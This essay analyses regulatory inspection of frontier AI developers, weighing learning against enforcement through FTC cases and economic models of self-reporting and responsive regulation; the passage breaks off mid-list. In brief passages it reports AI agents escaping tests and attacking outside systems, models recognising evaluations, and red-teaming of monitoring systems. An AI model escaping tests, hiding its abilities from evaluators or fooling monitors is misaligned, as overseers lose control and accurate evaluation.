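# Inspecting AI Developers to Learn and Inspecting Them to Enforce

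## What distinguishes the two kinds of inspection

Regulators inspect companies mainly to learn how something works or to find out whether someone broke a rule. Most inspection regimes do both. Combining the two matters more than usual in artificial intelligence, because the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models ("frontier developers") have most of the knowledge that officials would need to write sensible rules, and a company that expects punishment has reason to withhold some of it.

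Suppose an official asks a frontier developer how it tests a new model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone break into computer networks. If the official only wants to understand the practice, the most useful answer includes the weak points in the testing. An engineer might add that the model seems to recognise one of the tests, so its score probably understates what it can do. If the official is building a case, the company is better off passing the question to its lawyers, who will only describe the written procedure and attach the scores. Both answers can be entirely true, but the official learns something they would not have known to ask about only when the engineer answers.

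The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has used both kinds of inspection on OpenAI. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harm that companion chatbots may do to children and teenagers. It used its "6(b)" authority, which lets it run wide-ranging studies with no specific law enforcement purpose. On 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before possible litigation. According to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered documents on security incidents and safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

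The request for marketing materials suggests why inspection for enforcement discourages candour. The FTC can act against "deceptive" conduct, which roughly means a gap between what a company tells customers and what it does. If a company has advertised its safety testing, an engineer's remark that one of the tests is unreliable could be used alongside the advertising as evidence of deception.

### Terms

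An inspection is any examination of a company by officials, whether through questions, documents, tests or visits. The main purpose of an enforcement inspection is to establish whether a company broke a rule and to support a sanction. A learning inspection is mainly meant to inform the regulator, with no penalty planned for what officials find. The usual account of inspections describes only the first kind. For example, the *Regulatory Enforcement and Inspections Toolkit* from the OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, presents inspections as a way to enforce regulations and ensure compliance.

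The terms "audit", "investigation" and "supervision" describe the form of the work without specifying its purpose. An audit compares records or conduct with a standard set in advance, and an outside firm often carries it out. An investigation starts from a suspected breach and collects evidence about it. Supervision is ongoing oversight by officials who have access to information and discretion over how to respond. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills distinguishes supervision from the other two because supervisors see non-public material outside the normal investigatory process and do more than occasional compliance checks.

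An investigation is nearly always an enforcement inspection. An audit could be either kind, since the same check of a developer's test logs might lead to a guidance note or a fine. Supervision is designed to include both. A supervisor who reads a company's internal risk assessment may later offer informal advice, delay a product launch or start enforcement, and the company cannot tell in advance which will happen.

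### Four tests for a real inspection

Official labels are a poor guide to what a company is facing. Four questions do better:

1. Who picks the company and the topic?
2. Must the company cooperate?
3. What may officials do with what they find?
4. Who else gets to see it?

Here is how the two FTC exercises come out.

| | Chatbot study, September 2025 | Investigative demands, October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
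| Who picks | The FTC, with one set of topics for seven companies | The FTC, starting with two companies |
| Must they cooperate | Yes | Yes |
| Use of findings | Research, with enforcement possible later | Evidence for possible litigation |
| Who sees them | FTC staff, then readers of a public report | FTC staff, possibly a court |

The study was less clear-cut than the table suggests. Asking several companies the same questions at once (a thematic review) usually indicates that the purpose is to learn, because no single company is under suspicion. But Meador (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, supported the study by citing the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, and press reports about Meta's internal rules for chatbot conversations with children. OpenAI and Meta could reasonably read the study as partly about them.

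The third question probably matters most to a company's lawyers, and it is the one that calling the inquiry a "study" does least to answer. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the FTC can use any details from the research to open investigations or assist existing ones. It also reported that the agency had been looking into whether OpenAI violated consumer protection law with ChatGPT since 2023, so OpenAI was answering the study while under investigation over the same product. Meador wrote that if later, targeted inquiries showed a violation, the Commission "should not hesitate to act". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned companies that the FTC was laying the groundwork for possible policy or enforcement actions, which proved fairly accurate. *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the study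 would inform the agency's enforcement strategy as well as lawmakers, though FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson signalled a cautious start.

The study lacked a use restriction, which is a legal limit on taking information that a company gave for one purpose, such as learning, and using it for another, such as a penalty. Without one, "no specific law enforcement purpose" describes what officials intend now but does not prevent them from using the information for enforcement later.

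Inspection findings usually reach people beyond the official who gathers them. For example, an earlier FTC study of partnerships between large cloud providers and AI developers ended in a public staff report in January 2025. Sometimes the same person receives findings in two roles. Ferguson also co-chairs President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which in October 2026 announced an industry-wide mandate to notify and remediate incidents immediately, as Curi reported. A developer that complies is reporting to a body whose co-chair also runs the agency collecting evidence against it.

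### Compulsion and punishment

Both FTC exercises were compulsory, so the second question does not distinguish them. Whether a company must answer does not determine whether it is punished afterwards, so a compulsory answer is not necessarily dangerous for the company, nor a voluntary one safe.

An inspection can be compulsory even if its findings can't lead to penalties. A legislature could require developers to answer truthfully, fine them for refusing or giving misleading answers, and bar officials from penalising anything a truthful answer reveals. In its chatbot study, the FTC required truthful answers but was not barred from penalising what they revealed.

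Voluntary cooperation can be risky, too. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has had unusual access to developers' internal systems. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is about as close to a pure learning inspection as the private sector offers. On 30 September 2026, *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the FTC's investigation extended to METR, and Curi later reported that the agency planned to send demands to third-party AI organisations. Such a demand could cover notes about weaknesses that a developer had voluntarily shown METR.

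Public disclosures carry a similar risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had both told the public about AI agents that broke out of tests and attacked outside computer systems, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The FTC's October demands cover security incidents, so the companies may now have to produce evidence about events they made public themselves. The disclosures may not have prompted the probe, which the FTC opened in the summer, before an unreleased OpenAI model went rogue.

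### Why AI makes the choice harder

All regulators know less than the companies they inspect. The gap is wider with AI, partly because companies keep some of the most capable models in-house for months before anyone outside can use them, and may never release others. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic used its Mythos model widely during the later stages of the model's development.

Users complain about a released model, researchers test it and rivals compare it with their own, but a model used only inside the company provides none of this information. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined three American laws and bills and the EU's rules, and concluded that regulators cannot independently determine which internal models exist, what those models can do or how companies use them. Internal models may also be riskier. Developers often keep "helpful-only"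 models, which comply with any request, for research, and may let an internal model edit experimental code or launch training runs.

Officials often cannot compel facts about computing power, capabilities and use until they have shown that a law covers a particular company, but they need those facts to show it. Kwon and Casper's clearest example is a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials demand code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but only from companies they already knew to ask. New York's RAISE Act partly fixes this by making large developers register, though the register identifies only the developers, not their internal models. Both RAISE and California's SB 53 also provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, without giving officials test data to check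 them against. In Europe, the detailed report on a model is due when the developer places it on the market. For a model kept internal, regulators such as the EU AI Office mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

The power to compel is less useful here than it seems, because it works well only for documents that officials can name. To find out about a model they have never heard of, officials depend on an insider, an accident or the company's willingness to mention it.

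Many of the duties are also still broad principles. SB 53 and RAISE both have developers review their risk assessments when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", but neither statute defines "extensively". Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, a developer must reassess a model when it judges that it has reasonable grounds to believe that changes have "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Regulators need frank accounts of actual practice to define such terms precisely. But a company that doesn't know exactly what the law requires can't tell whether a frank account would admit a violation. A cautious lawyer would advise it to say little, even about practices that later turn out to be lawful.

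### What counts as candour

Candid disclosure means volunteering accurate, unfavourable facts that the regulator did not know to ask for. Officials can observe it by writing down their questions before the meeting and logging what the company tells them. A fact counts if it answers none of the written questions, makes the company's product or practice look worse, and holds up when later checked against incidents, whistleblowers' accounts or outside tests. The most informative number is the share the company volunteered of the unfavourable facts that it knew at the time and that eventually came to light.

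That number makes companies that hide things well look better than they should, because some facts never surface. It also depends on knowing what the company knew, and ignorance and concealment are hard to distinguish from outside. Anthropic, for example, apparently did not know about the vulnerabilities before Rein found them, in which case it could not have volunteered them.

Officials can rely less on a company's candour if they ask better questions. Charnock and colleagues' list of questions about internal models includes how long the models typically run without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days), what proportion of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether the developer has tested if it can get a model to fool its monitors consistently. When asked such a question, a company with a bad answer must give it, refuse or mislead, and refusing or misleading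 is easier to punish than failing to volunteer the information.

The same paper acknowledges why developers might hold back. Revealing that models work with high autonomy or little oversight could attract regulatory scrutiny, and limiting public disclosure to summaries does not stop a regulator from finding the practice concerning. The paper argues that disclosure still serves the developer, which can then fix a problem before it grows into a serious incident or an enforcement action. This seems right if the official first asks for a fix, but the argument fails if the official first opens a case, because the developer would then have been better off fixing the problem quietly.

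The volume of documents has little to do with the distinction. A 50-page demand may bring in an enormous number of documents but no volunteered facts, and their number can make the one important memo harder to find. A cooperative tone doesn't settle which kind of inspection it is either. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI responded publicly to the October demands by saying "We will engage constructively with the FTC". A company could say that before handing over everything or as little as the law allows.

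Evidence is needed on which arrangement brings out unfavourable facts and which gives officials knowledge they can turn into good rules. These could be different arrangements. A company might confide a serious weakness to an official who cannot tell whether its competitors share it. Seven guarded replies to the same question, however, could show a regulator which precautions are already common enough to require of everyone, even if no company volunteered anything. Learning this way can be slow. Nine months after the FTC sent out its chatbot orders, Miller and Swift still described the report as forthcoming.

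## Economic models of what a company tells an inspector

Economists have mostly studied a narrow form of candour called self-reporting, in which a company that has broken a rule tells the regulator before the regulator finds out. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) set out a simple model of this choice in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*. A company knows it has committed a breach. If it says nothing, officials will, with probability p, inspect it, find the breach and impose a fine F. If it reports the breach, it pays a smaller fine r for certain and nobody inspects it. A company that cares only about money compares r with pF, the average fine for staying silent.

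Suppose p is 0.2 and F is $10 million. Staying silent costs the company $2 million on average, so it reports if r is below that. The discount for reporting therefore has to be at least 1 − p, or 80% here. A 50% discount, which would cut the fine to $5 million, would get no reports from companies like this one. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts often fell short of the required level.

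As officials collect evidence, a company needs a smaller discount on its penalty to make reporting its own violation worthwhile. If a regulator already has enough of a developer's server logs to make detection 90% likely, a discount of just over 10% is sufficient. A regulator should therefore give the largest discounts to companies that come forward when it knows almost nothing, which is also when it has the most to learn.

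Setting r just below $2 million barely weakens deterrence, because a company deciding whether to break the rule expects to pay about $2 million either way. It also reduces the number of inspections. If 30 out of 100 companies break the rule and none report, a regulator that inspects one in five makes 20 inspections. If all 30 report, it inspects one in five of the other 70, or 14. But handling reports also costs money. With p at 0.2, the scheme saves money only if an inspection costs more than four times as much as processing a report.

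Kaplow and Shavell also allowed for inspectors who make mistakes. If inspectors miss the breach in 40% of the guilty companies they examine, staying silent costs a company only $1.2 million on average, and r has to be lower than that to make reporting worthwhile. Companies' candour helps a regulator build technical understanding, but a regulator that can't yet interpret a developer's test logs must offer more leniency to hear about the same breach.

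### Companies that would rather not know

All this assumes that the company knows about its breach. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, studied companies that have to pay to find out whether they are in breach. In one of their cases, the Coors Brewing Company reviewed its operations in Golden, Colorado, and discovered that spilled beer was releasing illegal ethanol emissions. Coors disclosed this, and the state health department sought more than $1 million in fines for breaches it would never have known about otherwise. Another brewer could reasonably have concluded that it was better off not checking its own emissions.

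Suppose p is still 0.2 and F is still $10 million, a product has a 10% chance of a fault that breaks a rule, and testing for the fault costs $150,000. A company that doesn't test expects to pay 0.1 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $200,000. A company that tests and reports whatever it finds pays $150,000, plus the reduced fine r if the fault is there. Testing has the lower expected cost only if r is below $500,000. With a reduced fine of $1 million, every company that already knew about its fault would report it, but no company that didn't know whether it had one would test.

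The company has less reason to test when faults are rare. If the chance of a fault is 5%, it would spend $3 million on testing for every fault it finds. That is more than the $2 million average fine it would avoid, so it won't test even if r is zero.

Cutting r to encourage testing also gives a company less reason to avoid deliberate breaches, because if it can confess and pay $500,000, it no longer expects to pay $2 million for one. Guerrero and Innes found a similar pattern across US states, where limited immunity for self-audited violations tended to reduce toxic pollution and sweeping immunity raised it.

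The worked example leaves out the effect that Pfaff and Sanchirico considered most important, which is that testing itself makes detection more likely because it produces documents that inspectors can find and employees who can talk. In their numerical example, the chance of detection is 15% for a company that hasn't investigated and 30% for one that has. With a $10 million fine, an undiscovered fault would cost the company $1.5 million on average, and a fault it had found and hidden would cost $3 million. Once it had tested, the company would accept a higher r than before. Because it anticipates this, it is less likely to test.

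Their basic remedy is to fine companies that haven't tested more heavily than companies that have, so that both expect to pay the same amount. Regulators usually can't observe whether a company tested, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three substitutes:

- **How officials found the breach.** In the example, 70% of the testers that officials catch have a revealing document, against 20% of the non-testers. Fining companies one and a third times the harm when such a document turns up, and eight times the harm when none does, makes the expected fine equal for both. (The article gives the lower figure as one-third, but the sums only work with one and a third.)
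- **Whether the company disclosed it.** Only a company that has tested has anything to disclose.
- **Whether the company would have fixed it.** An extra fine applies to harms that the company would have found worth fixing, had it known about them. This punishes ignorance more than knowledge, the reverse of the usual approach in criminal law.

Only one of these schemes requires the company to tell the regulator anything. Under the other two, a company that tests, finds a fault and repairs it without reporting it has fully complied. That is a good outcome if the aim is cleaner air, but it leaves a regulator trying to learn how often a new technology goes wrong without a record of the fault.

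Tests for dangerous model abilities fit this analysis fairly well. If a rule restricts the release of models that can plan a serious attack on a computer network, a developer that finds this ability has to report it, restrict the model or hide a result that several engineers have seen. A developer that never ran the test can release the model and truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Hadfield and Koh (2025) make the general point in a footnote to *An Economy of AI Agents*. Citing the economist Thomas Schelling, they write that ignorance has no value to someone deciding alone but can be an advantage when dealing with others.

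Developers have two reasons to test that the example omits. They want to know what their products can do, and an incident might cost them far more than a fine. These reasons probably explain much of the testing they already do. The incentive to stay ignorant should mainly affect tests whose results matter more to a regulator than to the developer.

The other difference, which makes things worse, is that a developer can choose how hard to look. Pfaff and Sanchirico assumed that a company either investigates or doesn't, and that investigating reveals everything. But a quick set of standard questions may find nothing, while specialists working for a month with good tools might get the same model to do something alarming. If a law merely requires "a test", the developer can run the quick version and honestly report a pass. To prevent this, officials have to know what a serious test involves.

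### When a report leads to tighter rules

A frontier developer may fear new requirements more than fines. If it tells officials that a common safeguard doesn't work, they may require a more expensive one. Neither model above includes this cost, so the example below is an illustration rather than a published result.

Let k be the cost to the company of the tighter rules that a report prompts. The company now reports only if r + k is below pF. With p and F as before, a k of $1.5 million means that r has to be below $500,000. If k is above $2 million, the company won't report even if the fine is fully waived. For a company with billions in revenue, a rule that delayed one release by a week could easily cost more than $2 million.

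A learning inspection sets r to zero but leaves k unchanged, and may even increase it, because the officials are there to gather material for rules. Removing penalties therefore does not by itself make a company candid. A use restriction that bars penalties wouldn't solve this unless it also stopped officials from using what they learned to write rules, which would defeat the purpose of the inspection.

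Scholz (1984), in *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, described something similar in pollution and workplace safety. He argued that companies are more likely to share newly discovered problems that no regulation covers if the agency will probably help solve them rather than write a simple rule and enforce it strictly. In the terms used here, help from officials is a benefit that offsets k.

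The size of k depends on what would happen if the company kept quiet. If officials would write the same rule after catching the company, silence only postpones part of the burden, and a full waiver works for k up to $2.5 million instead of $2 million. More importantly, officials may hear about the problem from someone else. Suppose a rule would cost a developer $5 million but has an 80% chance of being adopted whatever the developer says. Reporting then adds only $1 million to the developer's expected costs, so it should report if r is below $1 million. This favors thematic reviews, in which each company knows that a competitor may reveal the problem anyway.

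For some developers, k is negative. A company that already pays for an expensive safeguard would gain from a rule that made its rivals buy one too. It might willingly explain why the cheaper alternative fails, including how it failed in the company's own tests. Officials would learn something true, but they would hear more about weaknesses in rivals' methods than in those the company currently uses.

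The hardest case is a fact that reveals no violation. F is then zero, so silence costs the company nothing and any positive k is enough to keep it quiet. Much of what a regulator wants to know before it has written detailed rules falls into this category. Lawmakers can make silence costly by fining companies for misleading answers or for failing to report particular kinds of events, but such fines do little to encourage candid disclosure.

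### Promises that get harder to keep

The model so far assumes that the company trusts the regulator. Suppose instead that the regulator promises a full waiver, but the company thinks there is a probability m that it will impose the full fine anyway. Ignoring k, reporting costs mF on average and silence costs pF, so the company reports only if m is below p, that is, if it thinks a broken promise is less likely than detection. With p at 0.2, it has to be more than 80% confident that the regulator will keep its promise. If k is $1 million, it has to be more than 90% confident.

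A company has good reason to doubt the promise of leniency even if the official making it is sincere. Leniency is an easy way to get information before the company talks, but once the official has the information, leniency has only drawbacks. If the news is alarming, legislators and journalists will ask why a company that admitted to something so dangerous went unpunished. This pressure grows with the seriousness of the admission, so the promise is easiest to believe for minor faults. Pfaff and Sanchirico made the related prediction that companies may disclose their less severe harms in the hope that officials will then look less hard for the worst ones.

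Some leniency policies explicitly exclude the worst cases. In 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy under which a company could avoid the part of a fine that reflects a violation's gravity if it found the violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it within 10 days and corrected it within 60, among other conditions. The policy didn't cover repeated violations or those that had caused or might cause "serious harm". It only guided how the agency used its discretion, and companies worried that private litigants would use the disclosed information against them.

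An AI regulator would probably have to make similar exceptions. An official who learned that a developer was about to release a model with a serious ability to assist attacks, and without safeguards on that ability, could hardly ignore it. A promise not to fine the company for what it reveals is easier to believe than a promise not to act on the information, because the official can delay the release without breaking the promise about fines. The developer will still count the delay as part of k.

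The threat of inspection also has a credibility problem. If self-reporting works perfectly, every guilty company confesses and only innocent companies are left to inspect. Inspecting them looks like a waste of money, but if the regulator stops, p drops to zero and the next guilty company stays quiet. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared the inspection capacity a regulator must maintain to a peacetime army. They added that some companies will have nothing to report because they decided testing wasn't worthwhile, so officials will sometimes have to carry out the threat. If officials back down, they save money once but weaken the incentives of every company that notices.

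### Dealing with the same company repeatedly

Regulators and large companies usually deal with each other more than once, which gives both a reason to keep their word. Scholz modelled this as a repeated game between a company, which can comply or evade, and an agency, which can be flexible or strict. His example draws on two air pollution cases in California, and the other outcomes are hypothetical. For each combination of choices, it gives the annual reduction in pollution, which the agency wants to maximise, and the company's annual cost.

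| | Flexible agency | Strict agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company complies | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

In a single encounter, the company saves $1 million by evading and the agency gains 25 tons by being strict, whatever the other does. This creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 75 tons at a cost of $3 million although both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million.

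If the game repeats, the agency can play "tit for tat", starting out flexible, being strict with any company that evaded in the last round, and returning to flexibility once the company complies. Whether this works depends on w, the weight the company gives to the next round compared with the current one. w reflects both the ordinary discounting of future money and the chance that there will be a next round. In this example, the company does better by complying if w is above 0.5. Scholz estimated w at about 0.8 for an average industrial corporation. At that value, always complying costs the company a discounted total of $10 million, compared with $13 million for always evading.

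Cooperation was risky for both sides. In the successful California case, the company had to develop a new way to reduce emissions without formal approval, and the agency had to consent tacitly without knowing whether the company's estimates were right. The company sent formal letters about its progress, but the agency would discuss them only unofficially, by phone.

When the model is applied to candour, complying means telling officials about a problem and evading means hiding it. The model suggests several ways trust can fail, one of which is that officials take too long to discover that a company misled them. Scholz treated slower discovery as a longer round, so if discovery takes two years instead of one, w falls from 0.8 to 0.64. Extending his arithmetic to four years gives 0.41, which is low enough that the company does better by lying. A regulator would be in this position if it could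 judge a developer's account of its testing only after years of incidents.

The company must also expect to face the same kind of regulator again. If a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that the next government will abolish the agency or reverse its policy, a w of 0.8 falls to 0.48, just below the threshold. Agencies can be short-sighted too, because officials who expect to leave within a year may not care much about the next round. If the agency in the example wants the largest total reduction in pollution, it prefers cooperation only when its own w is above 0.5.

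Scholz also showed how an agency could exploit companies that cooperate. Compliant companies need less inspection, so the agency can spend the money it saves on scrutinising everyone more closely. It would spend most of that money on any company that resisted alone, so each keeps complying as the demands rise. Eventually compliant companies get the treatment originally meant for evaders. This is the repeated version of k. A developer might accept the first new rule that follows its disclosure and still withhold information because it expects more rules after that. The companies could resist together, which is difficult in a large industry but perhaps less so among a handful of frontier developers.

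### Responsive regulation

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) turned tit for tat into general advice for regulators. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement*, although critical of their model, calls it arguably the most influential model of enforcement in recent years. They picture enforcement as a pyramid, with most cases staying at the bottom, where inspectors use persuasion. If persuasion fails, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally permanent revocation. The regulator moves back down when the company cooperates.

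Their reasons go beyond the cost calculations in the models above. Braithwaite had studied coal mines, drug companies and nursing homes, and found that managers sometimes cared mainly about profit and sometimes about their patients, their workers or obeying the law. If inspectors only persuade, profit-minded managers take advantage, but if inspectors punish first, they insult the others and teach them to resist. Ayres and Braithwaite cite Chester Bowles, who worked in the US wartime price control office and estimated that 20% of companies will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the remaining 75% will obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% is convincing.

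They also observed that people in the same company may tell an inspector different things. Mine safety managers and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, explain that head office had refused to pay for a repair, and suggest where to look. In American and Australian nursing homes, staff gave inspectors a useful tip in nearly every inspection. The economic models leave this out because they treat the company as a single decision-maker. An engineer at a frontier developer doesn't personally pay F or k, and may want officials to insist on a test that managers have declined to fund.

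Friendly inspectors were told much more than those who acted like police. But Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that this information "can empower them as tough enforcers" later. Informants also had to believe that the agency sometimes punished people, because they talked partly to avoid punishment themselves. Responsive regulation therefore offers a company a good chance of a mild response if it fixes what officials find, but no guarantee that what it says won't be used against it. This should attract a company that expects to fix its problems, but a company has much less reason to talk if it can't fix a problem or can fix it only by withdrawing a product.

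A regulator needs the penalties in the middle of the pyramid. An agency whose only power is to take a television station off the air will almost never use it, and broadcasters know this. An AI regulator that could ban a model but not issue a modest fine could likewise do little about a late or evasive answer, and companies would learn that such answers were safe.

Ayres and Braithwaite consider an objection from the scholars Langbein and Kerwin that a company facing a patient regulator should delay, because negotiating postpones the expense and may win concessions. They reply that delay must itself push the company up the pyramid, with larger penalties and more frequent inspections. This suggests that requests for information should carry a deadline and a known consequence for missing it. They give more ground to another objection, that persuasion fails with a profit-seeking company the regulator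 will never meet again. But they argue that even with such a company, punishing every breach is too expensive for all but the most serious offences.

Friendly, repeated contact can also lead to capture, in which officials start serving the industry they oversee. Ayres and Braithwaite would bring in citizens' groups as a third party to watch both sides. This is a reasonable safeguard, but it makes a promise of leniency harder to believe, because every additional organisation that sees a company's admissions might publicise them or sue.

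Others doubt that a regulator can respond to the right thing. Baldwin and Black (2007), in *Really responsive regulation*, argue that regulators should consider not only a company's attitude but also how it operates and understands its situation, the institutions around the regulator, the different logics of the regulator's tools, and changes in all of these. A developer that gives officials a wrong account of its model may be misleading them, or it may have misunderstood the model. Moving up the pyramid would suit a developer that is misleading officials, but would do little to correct a misunderstanding. *Responsive Regulation (5)* (2020), a post on the Regulatory Frontlines blog, raises the possibility that political or social pressure determines the regulator's response, whatever the company did. If so, the company can't earn leniency by being candid, and tit for tat stops working because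 it depends on the regulator responding to the company's behaviour.

*Responsive regulation (4)* (2020), from the same blog, reviews the evidence and finds no general case for or against the approach. Its main practical finding is that front-line staff need training or written guidance, because they may otherwise apply the law inconsistently and show favouritism. Rechtschaffen (2000), writing about environmental law, preferred an approach that relies less on goodwill than responsive regulation does, keeping deterrence as the foundation and adding help with compliance, more flexibility and mandatory disclosure.

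Under tit for tat, a determined evader will get away with it once. In the pollution example, the agency loses 50 tons for one round. This problem matters more for AI than for nursing homes and breweries, because if a developer's first serious concealment involved a model that could do great and irreversible harm, there might be no useful next round in which to be strict. But Braithwaite's later summary, *responsive regulation*, describes starting low on the pyramid as a "presumption", which a regulator could set aside for a few abilities that it considered too dangerous. The regulator would then have to require specific tests for those abilities from the outset and check them itself, while relying on persuasion for everything else.

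## Models of where to inspect and when to write the rule

In the models above, the chance of inspection is given, but officials with few inspectors have to decide where to send them. They can catch more offenders now by inspecting where they already expect breaches, or they can inspect where they know little and perhaps learn something that changes where they look later.

Suppose a regulator oversees two groups of companies. Group A breaks a rule 30% of the time. Officials have rarely inspected group B, and think there is an 80% chance that its rate is 5% and a 20% chance that it is 50%. Group B's expected rate is therefore 14%, so an official who only wants to catch the next breach inspects group A.

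Now assume that one inspection of B reveals its true rate. Inspecting B first yields 0.16 fewer expected detections than inspecting A (0.30 minus 0.14). There is a 20% chance that B's rate is higher than A's, in which case every later inspection goes to B and catches 0.2 more breaches on average. The expected gain is 0.04 detections per later inspection, so starting with B increases total expected detections only if more than four inspections follow.

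Real inspections usually reveal less. If the official learns only whether one company in B broke the rule, a breach raises the estimate for B to 37% and a clean result lowers it to 10%. The gain shrinks to 0.01 detections per later inspection, and if the official must choose one group after that visit, it takes more than 16 later inspections for the visit to increase total detections. An inspector who spends the visit learning how companies in B work might get closer to the first case. So a learning inspection can lead to more detections overall, even before counting any help with writing rules.

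### When conditions change

The example also assumes that B's rate stays the same. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) models a regulator whose environment switches unpredictably between high and low risk, as when a new accounting loophole spreads and is later closed. Breaches happen only in the high-risk state, and the regulator finds them only by monitoring.

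Their most surprising result is that officials who update their estimates correctly, but monitor only when the expected harm exceeds the cost of monitoring, do no better in the long run than officials who ignore the data. As inspections find nothing, the updating officials lower their estimate of the risk until monitoring is only just worth its cost. They then monitor less and learn less, and the estimate stops falling because the danger may have returned. It never falls far enough for them to save anything by stopping.

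The best policy in the model is to keep monitoring somewhat beyond that point. This can also deter breaches, because companies know that officials who want information will keep looking. But the extra deterrence disappears if companies can see the same detection data as the officials. The model has many potential offenders who each rarely get an opportunity to offend, whereas a frontier developer knows its own inspection history and can probably guess its rivals'. I therefore expect an AI regulator to gain information from the extra monitoring, but not much of the extra deterrence.

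Data that arrive without an inspection make prediction more useful. Che and colleagues show this for whistleblowers and victims' complaints, and companies' routine reports can have the same effect. Gray, Shadbegian and Wolverton (2026), in *Evidence of How Electronic Reporting and Automated Auditing Affects Regulatory Compliance*, found that electronic reporting made plants' pollution reports more complete and reduced their discharges. Reported violations also rose, so a regulator that judged the programme by its violation count would have thought plants were doing worse.

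### Random audits of US taxpayers

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) explicitly sets aside some audits for exploration. Its operational audits target returns that probably understate the tax due, while its National Research Program audits a random sample of roughly 15,000 returns a year, almost line by line. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the IRS to see whether one set of audits could both raise revenue and estimate non-compliance across the population.

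Their method, adaptive bin sampling, works as follows:

1. A statistical model trained on past audits predicts how much each return understates the tax due.
2. The algorithm can select a few of the highest predictions outright. It sorts the returns into bins of similar risk, with a setting that controls how strongly selection favours risky ones.
3. It draws a bin, with riskier bins more likely to come up, and then picks a return at random from that bin.
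4. After the audits, it weights each result by the inverse of that return's chance of selection. A return with a 1 in 100 chance stands in for 100 returns.
5. It retrains the model on the new results and repeats the process the next year.

The researchers tested this on research audits from 2006 to 2014. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results arrived a year late. In the table, bias is how far the estimate of average under-reporting was off across repeated runs, and spread is how much the estimate varied between runs.

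| Selection method | Revenue found | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adaptive bin sampling, best revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a 10% random sample | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
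| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Adaptive bin sampling raised more than three times as much revenue as random selection, with almost no bias. The revenue differences among the first four rows are within the margin of error. A single estimate can still be inaccurate when bias is low. The typical error, which combines bias and spread, was about 31% for adaptive bin sampling but only 10% for selecting the highest predictions plus a small random sample. Henderson and colleagues still consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes, since nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. A regulator that needs only a rough picture of an industry might reasonably prefer the second method.

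The test replayed old audits, so taxpayers couldn't react to the new selection method. All of its data came from research audits. The IRS uses research audits to spot new kinds of non-compliance and to train the model that helps choose operational audits. It doesn't train that model on operational audits, which mostly cover people it already suspected.

The research audits also feed the official estimate of unpaid tax, $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The IRS published that figure six years after the period it covered, according to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The report also shows that examiners can miss under-reporting even in randomly selected returns. A statistical adjustment for what they had missed raised the estimate of under-reporting by individuals from $145 billion to $278 billion. Random selection corrects for looking in the wrong places,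 but an inspector who can't recognise a weak safety test will miss it at every company.

A research audit is a learning inspection without a use restriction. The IRS selects returns at random, so selection implies no suspicion, but it still adjusts a return if it finds an error. Compliant taxpayers bear much of the burden, and Henderson and colleagues report that the programme has been shrinking and is under pressure to shrink further. An inspection experiment in Gujarat, India, also suggests that officials' judgement can be better than random selection at finding serious offenders.

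There are only a handful of frontier developers, so choosing companies at random would achieve little. A regulator could instead visit all of them and randomly select what to examine at each, such as internal models, test reports or logged runs of AI agents. That would stop companies from choosing their best examples, and the regulator could use a large sample of logs to estimate how often a safeguard fails.

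### Companies that redesign after a penalty

Catching a breach may not end the harm. A company penalised for one manipulative chatbot feature might replace it with another that has the same effect, and officials then have to detect the new version. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, model this as a repeated game with limits on the size of penalties. It has three possible equilibria, or stable outcomes:

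- **Full compliance.** The company never starts the harmful conduct.
- **Harm until recognition.** The company continues until officials catch it, then stops.
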